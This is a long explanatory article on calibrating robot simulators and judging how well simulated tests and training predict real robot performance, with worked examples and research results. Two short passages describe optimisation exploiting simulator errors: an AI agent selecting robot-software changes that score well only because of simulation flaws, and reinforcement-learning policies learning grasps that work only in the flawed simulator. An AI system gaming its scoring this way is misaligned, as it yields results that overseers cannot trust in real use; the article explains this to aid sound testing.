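Video shows an object's shape and colour much more readily than its weight. A sealed cardboard box looks the same whether it contains pillows or books. *SceneAgent* (2026) notes, "Visual captures leave many physical properties unobserved", and defers accurate measurement of those properties to future work. *Phys2Real* (2025) observes that digital twins usually concentrate on appearance and use the physics engine's default values for everything else. Its method starts with an AI model's estimate of an object's physical properties, then updates the estimate as the robot handles the object.

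So a simulated warehouse's realistic appearance is weak evidence that its boxes will behave like real ones. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) compares several ways to build simulated scenes and lists separately where each gets its physical values. Some use defaults, others use an AI model's estimates, and the paper's own method calibrates the values against real observations.

### Calibrating with a sliding box

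To calibrate a simulator, engineers record a real machine, give the simulated machine the same commands, and adjust the simulator's unknown numbers until the two movements match. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, write this as a search for the parameters θ that minimise

Σ ‖f(s_t, a_t; θ) − s_(t+1)‖²

At time t the real machine was in state s_t and received command a_t. From these, the simulator f predicts the next state using the current guess for θ. The formula subtracts the measured next state from the prediction, squares the difference, and adds up the results over the recording. A common way to minimize this sum is to try a batch of guesses for θ, keep the best ones, and try a new batch close to them.

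An engineer wants to simulate a box sliding on a flat floor but doesn't know μ, the coefficient of friction between them. The engineer releases a real box at 1 metre per second, and it slides 0.17 metres before stopping. If μ is set to 0.2 in the simulator, the simulated box slides 0.25 metres, which is too far. At 0.4, it stops after only 0.13 metres. The simulated distance matches the real one when μ is about 0.30.

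This case is simple enough to solve without a search. The floor pushes up on the box with a force equal to its weight, mg, so friction is μmg. Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of μg, and a box that starts at speed v and slows at that rate travels

d = v² / (2μg)

Rearranging this gives μ = v²/(2gd) = 1² / (2 × 9.81 × 0.17) ≈ 0.30. *Dynamic Model of Planar Sliding* (2018) derives similar direct formulas for objects that turn as they slide, and recommends combining many measurements because each has some error. Even in this example, if the real release speed was 5 percent higher than the engineer thought, the estimate of μ should have been about 0.33.

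The mass, m, has dropped out of the formula. A heavier box presses harder on the floor and gets more friction, but it also takes more force to stop, and the two effects cancel. So the simulator matches this trial equally well whether the simulated box has a mass of 2 kilograms or 5.

Now the engineer uses the calibrated simulator to predict whether the robot can lift the box. Suppose the gripper squeezes it from both sides with a force of 30 newtons, and the friction between the rubber pads and the cardboard is 0.5. The two pads together can hold up 2 × 0.5 × 30 = 30 newtons, or about 3.1 kilograms. If the engineer left the mass at a default of 2 kilograms, the simulated robot lifts the box without trouble. If the real box weighs 5 kilograms, it stays on the floor. The simulator reproduced the slide perfectly, and its prediction about the lift was wrong. (The slide says nothing about the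 rubber pads either, since they never touched the box.)

### Identifiability

Engineers call a parameter identifiable from an experiment if changing it would change the measurements. Friction is identifiable from the slide but mass is not, so a thousand more slides at different speeds would improve the estimate of friction and leave the mass unknown. The amount of real data a simulator needs therefore depends heavily on which data engineers collect.

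The engineer could find the box's mass by pushing it once with a known force F and measuring its acceleration a while it slides. The mass is then m = F/(a + μg). With a 10-newton push and an acceleration of 2.06 metres per second squared, the mass is 2 kilograms. Putting the box on a scale is easier, and a robot can do something similar. The survey *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026) describes Scalable Real2Sim, which estimates an object's mass from force sensors while a robot picks it up and puts it down.

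A whole robot has the same problem on a larger scale. Sensors on an arm respond only to certain combinations of the masses of its parts, according to *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017), so some changes to the model would never show up in their readings. These combinations also depend on how the arm moves during the recording.

Friction can be hard to identify too. If a box sits still on a tilted shelf, friction must be strong enough to hold it, but any higher value would also fit. *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017) reports a similar problem with objects hitting a surface. Some impacts provide too little information to determine friction, and the values that best fit one impact could differ widely from those that best fit the next.

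More often, two parameters are identifiable in principle but hard to separate in practice. Shin and colleagues use the example of a mass that moves against damping, a resistance that grows with speed. Under some pushes, a heavier mass with less damping moves almost exactly like a lighter mass with more. They worked through a simplified version in which the position x changes at each step by θu − φẋ, plus some noise. Here u is the push, ẋ is the speed, θ is how strongly the object responds to a push, and φ is the damping. If the estimate of φ is wrong, the best-fitting estimate of θ will on average be wrong by

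(error in φ) × Σuẋ / Σu²

The fraction is large when the object is usually moving fast while someone is pushing it hard. It helps to vary the pushes so that the motion depends mostly on θ at some moments and mostly on φ at others. Pushing harder throughout doesn't help, because the object's speed rises too.

The researchers then ran both kinds of trial, one with a sustained push and one alternating between strong and weak pushes, in a simulation where they knew the correct parameters. Calibration matched both recordings almost as closely as the noise allowed, but the sustained push produced the wrong parameters. An engineer could not have detected this from how well each simulator matched its own recording. The model from the sustained push made much larger errors on a new movement that the researchers had kept out of calibration, while the model from the alternating pushes predicted that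 movement almost perfectly.

### Overfitting and held-out scenarios

Adding adjustable parameters to a simulator can cause a different problem. Suppose the engineer releases the box from three places on the floor and it slides 0.16, 0.17 and 0.18 metres. A single friction value of 0.30 misses two of these by about a centimetre. If the engineer gives each place its own value (0.32, 0.30 and 0.28), the simulator matches all three.

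The floor may really be grippier in one place, in which case the extra detail improves the simulator. Or the differences may come from small errors in the release speed. In that case the engineer has fitted the simulator to those errors, which is called overfitting, and it will predict the next slide worse than the simpler version would. The engineer needs a few new slides to tell which explanation is right, because the original three are consistent with both.

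For this reason engineers keep some real tests, called held-out scenarios, out of the calibration. These scenarios have to resemble the job the simulator is for. More slides on the same floor would reveal the overfitted friction values, but a simulator with the wrong mass would still pass them all. Only a test such as a lift would reveal that error. Anyone who reports that a simulator matched its held-out scenarios should also say how much those scenarios differed from the calibration tests.

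### How well calibration works on real robots

Yin and colleagues calibrated a simulated copy of the G2, a robot with seven joints in each arm, in stages to separate the effects of different parameters. They first moved the joints at constant speed, which reveals friction and damping but little about mass. They then moved the joints back and forth to measure how the motors resist changes in speed. Finally, they moved several joints together to estimate the masses of the arm's parts. When they replayed recorded commands in the simulator, the typical error in a joint's angle ranged from 0.035 to 1.002 degrees, depending on the joint and the movement.

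An error of one degree at the shoulder would move a hand 70 centimetres away by about 1.2 centimetres, which is fine for lifting a box but too much for plugging in a cable. The researchers also point out that joint angles make the simulator look more accurate than it is, because the arm's controller keeps pulling each joint back towards its target. A simulated joint can therefore end up in the right place even if the forces are wrong, so they reported errors in the joint forces separately.

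They also calibrated five objects: a kettle, a box of gum, a sponge, a shuttlecock and a pen. The simulated robot ran the same commands as the real robot, and the object had to move through contact alone, without the software attaching it to the gripper. The researchers adjusted the contact settings and, for some objects, the shape, balance and starting position, but kept each object's mass at a value chosen beforehand.

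The errors for the kettle and the sponge fell, but the errors for the gum box rose in two of the physics engines, PhysX and MJWarp, and the shuttlecock's error in PhysX rose slightly, from 20.47 to 21.05 pixels in the camera image. The pen's error fell from 9.72 to 9.31 pixels, but the researchers rejected the new settings because a closer match on camera did not establish that the robot could complete the task. They call their fitted contact values "effective" parameters, meaning that the values make this simulator behave properly but may not match any object's true friction or stiffness. Such a value can partly compensate for errors elsewhere in the engine, which would explain why it may not work in another engine. The researchers also caution that replaying the same recordings is not an independent test.

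Robot joints are easier to calibrate than contact. *PyRUA-Dex* (2026) describes fitting the friction and rotor inertia of each joint in a robot hand by having the real and simulated joints follow the same movements at three speeds. The remaining difference was about as small as the real hand's error in following its commands, 0.11 to 0.22 degrees. This accuracy mattered because the hand's programs detect touch from a joint lagging behind its command, so a badly modelled joint would make them detect contact that hadn't happened. But the paper did not calibrate the stiffness of the contact itself. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) reports that fitting a walking robot's motor parameters cut the average drift between its simulated and real positions from 1.13 metres to 0.16 metres.

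Shin and colleagues got a smaller improvement on the K1, a real humanoid robot. They chose movements that would help them distinguish the effects of different parameters, fitted 60 parameters for the robot's motors and joints, and tested the simulator on movements they hadn't used for fitting. This reduced the overall prediction error by 14.4 percent from the standard settings, while fitting with ordinary movements reduced it by 11.9 percent. The typical error in joint angle fell only from 1.146 to 1.074 degrees, and the researchers found limited improvement in controlling the robot.

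Their method had worked far better when the "real" robot was also a simulation. In that test, a four-legged robot fell in 22 percent of trials with a policy trained on the standard settings, and in less than 1 percent with a policy trained after calibration. The researchers suggest that the K1's onboard sensors limited which parameters they could identify. Another likely reason is that the simulated target used the same equations as the simulator, so the right parameter values could remove all the error. For a real robot, some of the simulator's equations are also wrong, which no parameter values can correct.

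### Hand-built simulators, world models and Antioch's hybrid

In a hand-built simulator, people write the equations and use calibration to set a limited number of values. This requires little real data, and engineers can inspect the result or change one thing at a time. If a simulated box is too light, someone can find its mass and correct it. The approach works poorly for behavior that people do not know how to describe accurately in equations, such as the way a half-empty bag of flour sags in a gripper.

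A world model removes the need to write equations. In the kind Wing VC describes as useful for simulation, a neural network takes the last few frames of video and an action, and generates what the camera would see next. Cloth and liquids need no special treatment if the recordings contain enough of them. But the network has to learn everything from those recordings, including facts that are built into a hand-written simulator, such as that a box doesn't change size when it leaves the camera's view. The recordings also have to show what the robot did, so egocentric video isn't enough by itself. The sliding box's problem applies throughout. If heavy boxes in the recordings usually look heavy, the model may mispredict how a small box full of batteries will move, and an engineer can't fix this by correcting the mass because the model has no setting for it.

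Antioch programs a machine's known properties, such as its shape and sensor layout, into the simulator and learns the rest from data, because world models need far more real-world data than most robotics teams have. The company wrote that its goal is a fully learned simulator but that a hybrid is the practical way to get there, according to The Next Web.

This order makes sense for its customers. A company building its first delivery drone knows the drone's shape to within a millimetre from the design files, so it would waste scarce flight recordings by using them to teach a network that shape. It can save the recordings for what the design files leave out, like the effect of a gust of wind near a wall.

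"The rest" can cover a wide range of methods. At the simple end, engineers calibrate a few numbers in hand-written equations. They can also train a small network to predict and correct the simulator's remaining error. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) describes a third approach, which fits MuJoCo's friction, stiffness and damping to a small number of real recordings, then uses the calibrated engine to generate many collisions for training a neural simulator. This reduces the need for real data, but the network will also learn any mistakes in MuJoCo's contact rules. Nebius reports that Antioch runs conventional physics engines and world models on its computers, along with differentiable engines, which speed up calibration by calculating how much each parameter affects the result.

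As Antioch learns more of a simulator from data, the simulator can overfit more easily, and customers must rely more on held-out scenarios to detect it. Jason Mitura, the Ring executive whom Antioch quoted in September, said that Antioch's simulations had "closely matched" Ring's physical tests, including scenarios that Ring had deliberately kept out of calibration. That is the right kind of check, but his statement didn't include the size of the errors or how much the held-out scenarios differed from those used for calibration.

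## Testing robots in simulation and checking the predictions

Antioch's customers use the calibrated simulator mainly to look for faults. Nebius says an engineer can start a simulation environment in less than five minutes. One scenario for the warehouse robot might have a damp box in dim light, and another might have a box hanging over the edge of the shelf. The simulator records each run, so the engineer can replay any that end with a dropped box.

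An AI agent can then analyse the recording of a failure, propose a change to the robot's software, and run the new version through another batch of scenarios to check whether the change helped. A human engineer reviews the result. Langshur compared Antioch to coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code, which have sped up software development in a similar way.

But a coding tool can run the actual program, while Antioch's agent can only run the robot in a simulated world that is wrong in places. An agent that tries many changes and keeps the best will pick some that score well only because of those errors. Suppose the simulated gripper pads hold cardboard slightly too well. A change that loosens the grip would then crush fewer simulated boxes without dropping any, but the real robot would drop boxes. The reviewer could not see this in the simulated scores. So the more changes the agent tries,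 the more important it is to test the chosen one on a real robot.

Nebius says Antioch can stream a simulation to an engineer's browser at over 100 frames a second, or over 60 when it includes several robots and demanding perception software. Without a display, simulations run faster than real time, according to Nebius. The company also says Antioch has run 40 percent more simulations in parallel since moving to Nebius from another cloud provider. Its claim about the full simulation cycle is ambiguous and could mean that a cycle takes up to 50 percent less time or runs up to 50 percent faster.

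One Antioch customer is developing a four-legged robot that surveys warehouses. To test new control settings or sensor arrangements, the customer used to stage a warehouse and run tests for weeks. With Antioch, it gets results in hours and covers more conditions. Nebius also says "model accuracy" improved, but gives no number. Nebius sells computing to Antioch, which sells simulation to robot companies, so both benefit from favorable reports. The speeds are still believable, because adding computers is a reliable way to run more simulations. But they aren't evidence of how well the simulation predicts what happens in a real warehouse.

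### Why 3,000 runs

Rare failures are the best argument for running so many tests. The 3,000 clean lifts that the warehouse robot needs to show a failure rate below 0.1 percent are the number that a robot with exactly that failure rate would complete only 5 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below a small value p, engineers need about 3/p attempts with no failures. For a rate below one in 1,000, that is about 3,000 attempts, but a single failure raises the total needed to about 4,740. A rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts with no failures. If each attempt takes two minutes, one real robot would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night. A thousand simulated robots running at real speed would finish in an hour.

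The 95 percent confidence applies only to the simulated robot, though. Suppose one real box in 200 has a loose flap that catches on the shelf, and nobody has put loose flaps in the simulator. The robot could pass 30,000 simulated lifts, or 30 million, and still drop one real box in 200. Engineers would need about 600 real lifts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such drop.

### The evidence from Ring and Launchpad

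Ring has made the strongest public statement about the accuracy of Antioch's simulator. In Antioch's announcement, as reported by SiliconANGLE, Mitura described the close match with physical tests and said Ring could now rely on simulation with a confidence "that wasn't previously possible". Koetsier put this more strongly, writing that Ring was "validating that Antioch's simulations accurately mirror real-world results".

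Neither company has published the results behind the statement. Mitura didn't give the size of the errors, the product, the tasks or the number of physical tests. The number of tests matters. Suppose a simulator predicts that a device will pass 95 percent of the time, and the device passes 19 of 20 real tests. The observed rate matches the prediction, but a device with a true pass rate of 80 percent would do at least as well about 7 percent of the time. A useful report would list the held-out scenarios, with the predicted result, the real result and the number of trials for each. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R)* (2026) describes a related check, in which engineers carry out the same interactions in a simulated and a real scene and compare how the objects respond.

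Most people know Ring for its doorbells and home security cameras. If the tests involved products like these, the simulator had to reproduce light, lenses and moving people accurately, but not grip or friction. Errors can also accumulate when a simulated robot handles objects. If the robot misjudges the position of a box, it may push the box somewhere new, and the simulator's next error adds to the first. A fixed camera that mistakes a dog for a person doesn't change its next image. Ring's result is therefore encouraging for companies that make cameras and sensors, but weak evidence for companies whose robots handle things.

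Launchpad makes manufacturing systems, so its experience could be more relevant to handling objects. According to The Next Web, its chief executive, Jon Quick, said that Antioch had helped Launchpad get to market faster and that Launchpad can now test every scenario its systems will meet in production. No company can know that it has thought of every scenario, and Quick did not compare any simulated results with real ones. The best public evidence on testing robots in simulation comes from academic and corporate researchers who have published both.

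### How researchers measure agreement

Suppose engineers test three policies for the warehouse robot, both on a real shelf and in a simulator. (The numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 45% |
| C | 55% | 50% |

The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, r, which shows how closely the points would follow a straight line if the engineers plotted one column against the other. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Here r is 0.93, but it doesn't reflect that the simulator's success rates are 10 percentage points too low on average. It would be 1 even if the simulator gave exactly half of every true success rate.

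The simulator also puts B and C in the wrong order. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the rankings, is 0.5. This makes the mistake look worse than it is, since B and C are almost equally good. A third measure, mean maximum rank violation, gives more weight to ranking mistakes between policies whose real success rates are further apart. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all the policies. A is in the right place and scores 0, while B and C score 5 points each, so the average is 3.3 points. If the simulator had swapped only A and B, the average would have been 13.3 points.

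With few policies, luck can produce a good score on any of these measures. Ranking five policies at random would give a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12 percent of the time.

### SIMPLER, REALM and a comparison of simulators

The rank violation measure comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests that Xuanlin Li and colleagues published in 2024. Until then, researchers usually had to train a policy partly in a simulator before they could test it there, because a policy trained on real camera images often failed when given simulated ones. Li's team matched the look of the simulated scenes and the movement of the robot arms to specific real setups, and found that the simulator ranked existing policies much as real tests did. SIMPLER covered only a few skills, about ten objects and a single camera view.

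*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to seven skills, several camera views and over 3,500 objects. The researchers tested three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. They calibrated the friction and motor inertia of a simulated arm against recordings of a real one, and built an approximate simulated copy of a scene in their laboratory that the models had not seen in training. They ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts at seven tasks, under five kinds of change, such as different lighting or a differently shaped object. They gave partial credit for each stage completed, such as reaching an object, grasping it and lifting it.

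The real and simulated scores rose together, both overall and under each kind of change, and most points lay close to the line where the two are equal. The researchers also report p below 0.001 for every correlation, but with 800 pairs, a correlation of only 0.12 would meet that threshold. The closeness to the line is much better evidence, because it means the simulator got the scores about right as well as their order.

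*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gave REALM a harder test, alongside SIMPLER and a third simulator, VLA-Arena. The researchers ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks, changing the lighting or image quality, the arrangement of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object itself. They made 1,115 real attempts and 11,800 simulated ones. The table gives averages over the kinds of change that each simulator supports, with rank violation in percentage points.

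| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 12.8 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 6.0 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 3.0 |
| REALM, after brief extra training of the policies | 0.878 | 0.875 | 1.5 |

SIMPLER had matched real-world rankings in its developers' own tests but came last here, where the policies and tasks were different. So a company cannot assume that a simulator somebody else has validated will work for its own robot.

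The averages also hide large differences between types of change. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its Spearman correlation was zero when they changed the lighting and image quality. A developer who checked it only on reworded instructions would have missed this failure. REALM was the only one of the three to rank the changes correctly by difficulty. In the real tests, unfamiliar objects hurt the policies most, followed by new layouts. VLA-Arena ranked new layouts as the hardest, which could lead engineers to prioritize the wrong problem.

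Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the real tests. The researchers made five real attempts for each policy, task and kind of change, or about 45 per policy for each kind of change. A success rate near 50 percent measured from 45 attempts has a standard error of about 7 points, so two similar policies could easily swap ranks by chance, and even a perfect simulator would not have scored 1 on every measure.

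The last row of the table shows results for policies that got a little extra training in the simulator before being tested there, to make them less likely to fail merely because simulated images look unfamiliar. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies adapted so closely to the simulated tasks that the tests were a worse guide to which changes would hurt them in reality than tests with no extra training. Another drawback, for a company about to ship a product, is that the policy it tests in simulation is not exactly the one it plans to install.

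### Testing inside a world model

Building a scene for a conventional simulator can take months if it has to look real enough for a policy trained on real images. World models avoid much of this work because they can start from a photograph. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) turned Google's video generator Veo 2 into such a model by training it further on robot recordings. The model generates matching images for all four of the robot's cameras, the policy responds with new movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

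The Google DeepMind team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The team checked the world model's predictions with over 1,600 real trials. In familiar conditions, the model ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

The team then used an image editor to add things the policies had not seen in training, such as a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to pick up, and recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the predicted and real success rates across the four kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86, with a mean maximum rank violation of 6 points. Because the correlation is based on only four kinds of change, it is much less certain than you would expect from the number of trials. The world model correctly predicted that new objects would cause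 the most trouble, and its videos showed why. When told to pick up a pink brush, the robot often went for a banana, which was more familiar.

World models also let engineers stage accidents without hurting anyone. In one generated scene, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on the keyboard. The team reproduced both mistakes with a real robot and props. This is a good use for a simulator even if the success rates it predicts are wrong, because engineers can check each suspected fault with a single real test.

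Physical contact is the weakness, as it is for hand-built simulators, but the errors are stranger. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Eight seconds is also short for a task like making a bed.

Later world models have produced higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a network of test stations that run blind comparisons of policies on real robots. The researchers recreated RoboArena's tests for eight policies in their world model and had an AI model judge the videos, which took the equivalent of 100 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip. The correlation improved as they added trials from more places and tasks, because errors in individual trials partly cancel out in an average. The result is therefore good evidence that a world model can be used to distinguish a strong general-purpose policy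 from a weak one, but much weaker evidence of how one policy will perform on one customer's shelf.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on four tasks, using starting positions like those in the world model's training data. That model's predicted scores were slightly too high, whereas Veo's were too low. Engineers therefore have to measure the error for their own robot, because no standard adjustment will correct every world model's predictions.

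### How many real tests a simulator can replace

A company can keep doing real tests and use simulation to get more out of each one. Suppose the warehouse robot lifts the box in 84 of 100 real trials. Engineers recreate the same 100 trials in the simulator, and the robot succeeds in 90 percent of them. They then simulate 10,000 other trials from the same range of conditions, and it succeeds in 86 percent. The 100 real trials seem to have been easier than average, so the engineers should lower their estimate of 84 percent slightly.

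Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use an established statistical method, called control variates, to calculate how much. If F is a real result and G is the simulated result for the same scenario, the corrected estimate is

average F − β × (average G in the paired scenarios − average G in the extra scenarios)

If β is 0.5 for the warehouse robot, the estimate falls by half of the 4-point difference, to 82 percent. The simulator's general overestimation of success does not affect the estimate, because it raises both averages of G and cancels out when the engineers subtract one from the other.

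The best β depends on how closely F and G move together. With n real tests and so many extra simulations that the last average is practically exact, the variance of the estimate, a measure of how much it would jump around if the engineers repeated the whole exercise, is

(1/n) × [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)]

Here Cov(F, G) is the covariance, which is positive when F and G tend to be high together. The expression is smallest when β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G). Putting that value back in gives

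(1/n) × Var(F) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between F and G. Without a simulator, the variance would be Var(F)/n. The simulator therefore cuts the variance to 1 − ρ² of what it was, and the company needs only that fraction of the real tests to get an equally precise estimate.

| Correlation ρ | Real tests needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
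| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.1 | 990 |

The savings drop quickly. A correlation of 0.5 looks respectable but saves only a quarter of the real tests.

RoboWorld's 0.989 compares the average scores of different policies, while ρ here compares individual scenarios for a single policy, so the 0.989 should not be looked up in this table. Predicting individual scenarios is much harder, partly because real robots are unpredictable. Suppose half of the boxes are easy, with a 90 percent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 50 percent chance. A perfect simulator would predict each box's chance exactly, but not how any particular lift would turn out. The variance of the chances is 0.04 and the variance of the outcomes is 0.21, so ρ² can be at most 0.04/0.21 ≈ 0.19, and even a perfect simulator would reduce the number of real tests needed by only about 19 percent.

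### Results from cars and robots

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, got their best result with self-driving cars. They took 138 real drives through intersections, recreated them in a simulator, and added 781 other simulated drives. They wanted to estimate how close the car came to the nearest other vehicle, on average. The correlation was 0.995, and the variance fell by 82.9 percent. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision. (With unlimited simulated drives, a correlation this high would have cut the variance by 99 percent. With k extra simulations, the fraction left is 1 − ρ²k/(k + n).)

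The cars were a favourable case because the simulator rebuilt each scene from the recording of a real drive, and the same driving policy controlled the car in both the real drive and the simulation. The result was also a distance in metres, which gives more information than a pass or a fail.

The method barely helped with a four-legged robot. The researchers measured how accurately the robot followed commands to walk at different speeds in 200 real tests and their simulated copies. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3 percent. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small neural network to predict the real result from the simulated result and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used for the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6 percent. The robot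 had learned to walk in simulation and did walk in the real tests, so a simulator can evidently be good enough to train a robot and still be almost useless for predicting which commands it will follow badly.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method, SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For each estimate, they used real and simulated tests of 60 of these objects, plus simulated tests of hundreds or thousands of other objects.

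For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation was 0.72, and SureSim saved just over 25 percent of the real tests. For a more general policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20 percent. The 1 − ρ² formula would give savings of 52 and 35 percent. SureSim saves less partly because it always applies the simulator's correction in full, whereas *Sim2Val* picks the best β, and partly because its range is guaranteed to contain the true average with the stated probability, however few tests there are.

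That guarantee is useful because *Sim2Val* has to estimate the variance from the same small set of real tests, and if the estimate is too low, the engineers will be overconfident. Badithela and colleagues tried the control variates method on a case where they could calculate the true average, and found that its ranges could miss that average more often as they added simulations. The reduction from 807 drives to 138 therefore depends on an approximation that may not hold for a company with only 20 or 30 real tests.

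SureSim saved nothing in a third experiment. The researchers had tested π0 with objects in four starting positions, one of which was hard in both reality and simulation. When they left that position out, the correlation dropped from 0.59 to −0.05. The simulation had correctly shown that this position was hard but could not predict the smaller differences among the others. The robot, policy and simulator had not changed, so the correlation depends on the choice of tests as well as on the simulator. A company could raise its own figure just by including a few obviously hard scenarios.

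### Why some real tests remain necessary

In the experiment with all four starting positions, SureSim's range stopped narrowing after about 500 extra simulations. The researchers went up to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the differences between the real and simulated results in the 60 pairs still limited how narrow the range could get. Only more real tests or a better simulator could lower that limit.

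Leaving out all real tests would be worse. If a simulator overestimates performance by 10 points, 50,000 runs will give a very precise estimate that is 10 points too high. The simulated results would not reveal the error, and their precision would make the estimate more tempting to believe.

Both methods also estimate averages, so they are a poor fit for rare failures, which were the reason for running so much simulation. If a robot fails once in 1,000 attempts, 60 real tests will contain no failures 94 percent of the time. The engineers then have no real failures to compare with the simulated ones, so they can't tell how well the simulator predicts them. Luo and colleagues point out that a company also has to examine the worst cases and target known ways of failing. Simulation can help engineers decide where to look, as Veo did with the scissors, but it can't establish that the real failure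 rate is below one in 1,000.

The comparison between real and simulated results also goes out of date. Suppose the simulator predicted 95 percent for the first warehouse and the robot managed 85, so the engineers now subtract 10 points from every prediction. A second customer's warehouse is dustier, which makes the gripper pads slip. The simulator predicts 94 percent, the engineers expect 84, and the robot manages 70. A new gripper or policy can cause the same problem, and companies use simulators because they change grippers and policies so often.

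Both methods assume that engineers choose their real tests at random from the conditions the robot will work in. Robot teams tend to collect difficult or interesting cases instead, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, which would bias the estimate even in a single warehouse. Tests from the first warehouse are also not a random sample of conditions in the second, so after any significant change, a company needs a new set of paired tests before it can trust the simulator's predictions. A few dozen may be enough to detect a 14-point error like the one in the second warehouse, but detecting an error of one or two points would take hundreds or thousands.

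## Training robots on simulated data alone

A company could try to train its robots without real-world data while still testing them on real machines. In the strictest version, the policy learns from no real-robot recordings before engineers install it on a robot. Researchers have trained walking robots this way for years, and several groups have now done it with robots that pick things up, open doors and plug in cables. Some of these robots learn by trial and error in the simulator, while others copy demonstrations that a program generates there.

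### Trial and error

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, used reinforcement learning to teach a 100-kilogram humanoid called TOCABI to walk. The policy runs 125 times a second. Each time, it receives 47 numbers, including the angle and speed of each leg joint, the robot's tilt and the requested walking speed. It returns 12 commands, one for each leg joint. The scoring rule awards points for matching the requested speed and for a natural gait, and deducts points for wasted energy, hard impacts and jerky movements. The training software searches for the parameters θ that give the highest value of

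J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ·r_t]

where r_t is the score at step t, γ is a number that makes later points count for slightly less, and E means the average over many attempts.

At first the commands are close to random and the simulated robot falls over. The commands always include some randomness, so every attempt is a little different. A second network, called the critic, predicts how many points the robot will earn from each situation onward. The software makes a movement more likely in similar situations if it earns more than the critic predicted, and less likely if it earns less. Engineers need the critic only during training, so it can use information that the real robot could not measure, such as the exact shape of the ground ahead.

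Robots can practice quickly in simulation. In 2022, Nikita Rudin and colleagues ran thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, at the same time. According to He and Xu's 2026 survey, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, ANYmal learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the policies then worked on the real robot.

Reinforcement learning also tends to exploit a simulator's mistakes. If a simulated hand earns points for holding a screwdriver by an edge that would slip in reality, the policy will learn to hold it there. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes policies from an earlier method, DexMachina, that handled screwdrivers almost perfectly in simulation but did poorly on real robots, where their grasps were unstable and the hands overshot or hit the table.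 The researchers suspect that these policies had exploited errors in the simulator. Their own method, which guides the robot with human hand movements, transferred better, but no method they tried worked with scissors on a real robot.

### Generated demonstrations

Imitation learning needs demonstrations of the task, and in a simulator a program can provide them. Ai2, an American research institute, has built a collection of simulated places for this purpose. Its *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026) lists over 230,000 indoor scenes, 130,000 objects and 42 million ways for a gripper to hold them.

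*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how Ai2's researchers turned these scenes into training data. Their software picks a scene, adds objects and has a planning program do a task, such as putting a mug into a bowl. The simulator stores the mug's exact position, so the planner doesn't need to recognize it. The planner chooses one of the stored grasps, checks that the arm can reach it, moves the arm there and closes the gripper. If something goes wrong, it plans again. The software records the robot's simulated camera images and the planner's commands during the run. A policy trained on these recordings learns to do the same tasks using camera images instead of exact positions.

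The researchers generated 1.7 million demonstrations this way. He and Xu note that Google's RT-1 project spent 17 months collecting about 130,000 with 13 real robots.

A planner's demonstrations are not enough on their own to train a policy, because the policy will make mistakes that the planner never would. Ai2's researchers therefore added noise to the planner's commands and kept some failed grasps that were followed by a second try. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) trained a policy on about 200,000 generated demonstrations of kitchen tasks, ran it in other simulated homes, and trained it again with 22,000 recordings of its own behaviour added. The final policy completed 38 of 100 attempts in a physical mock kitchen, compared with 14 for a version trained without those recordings.

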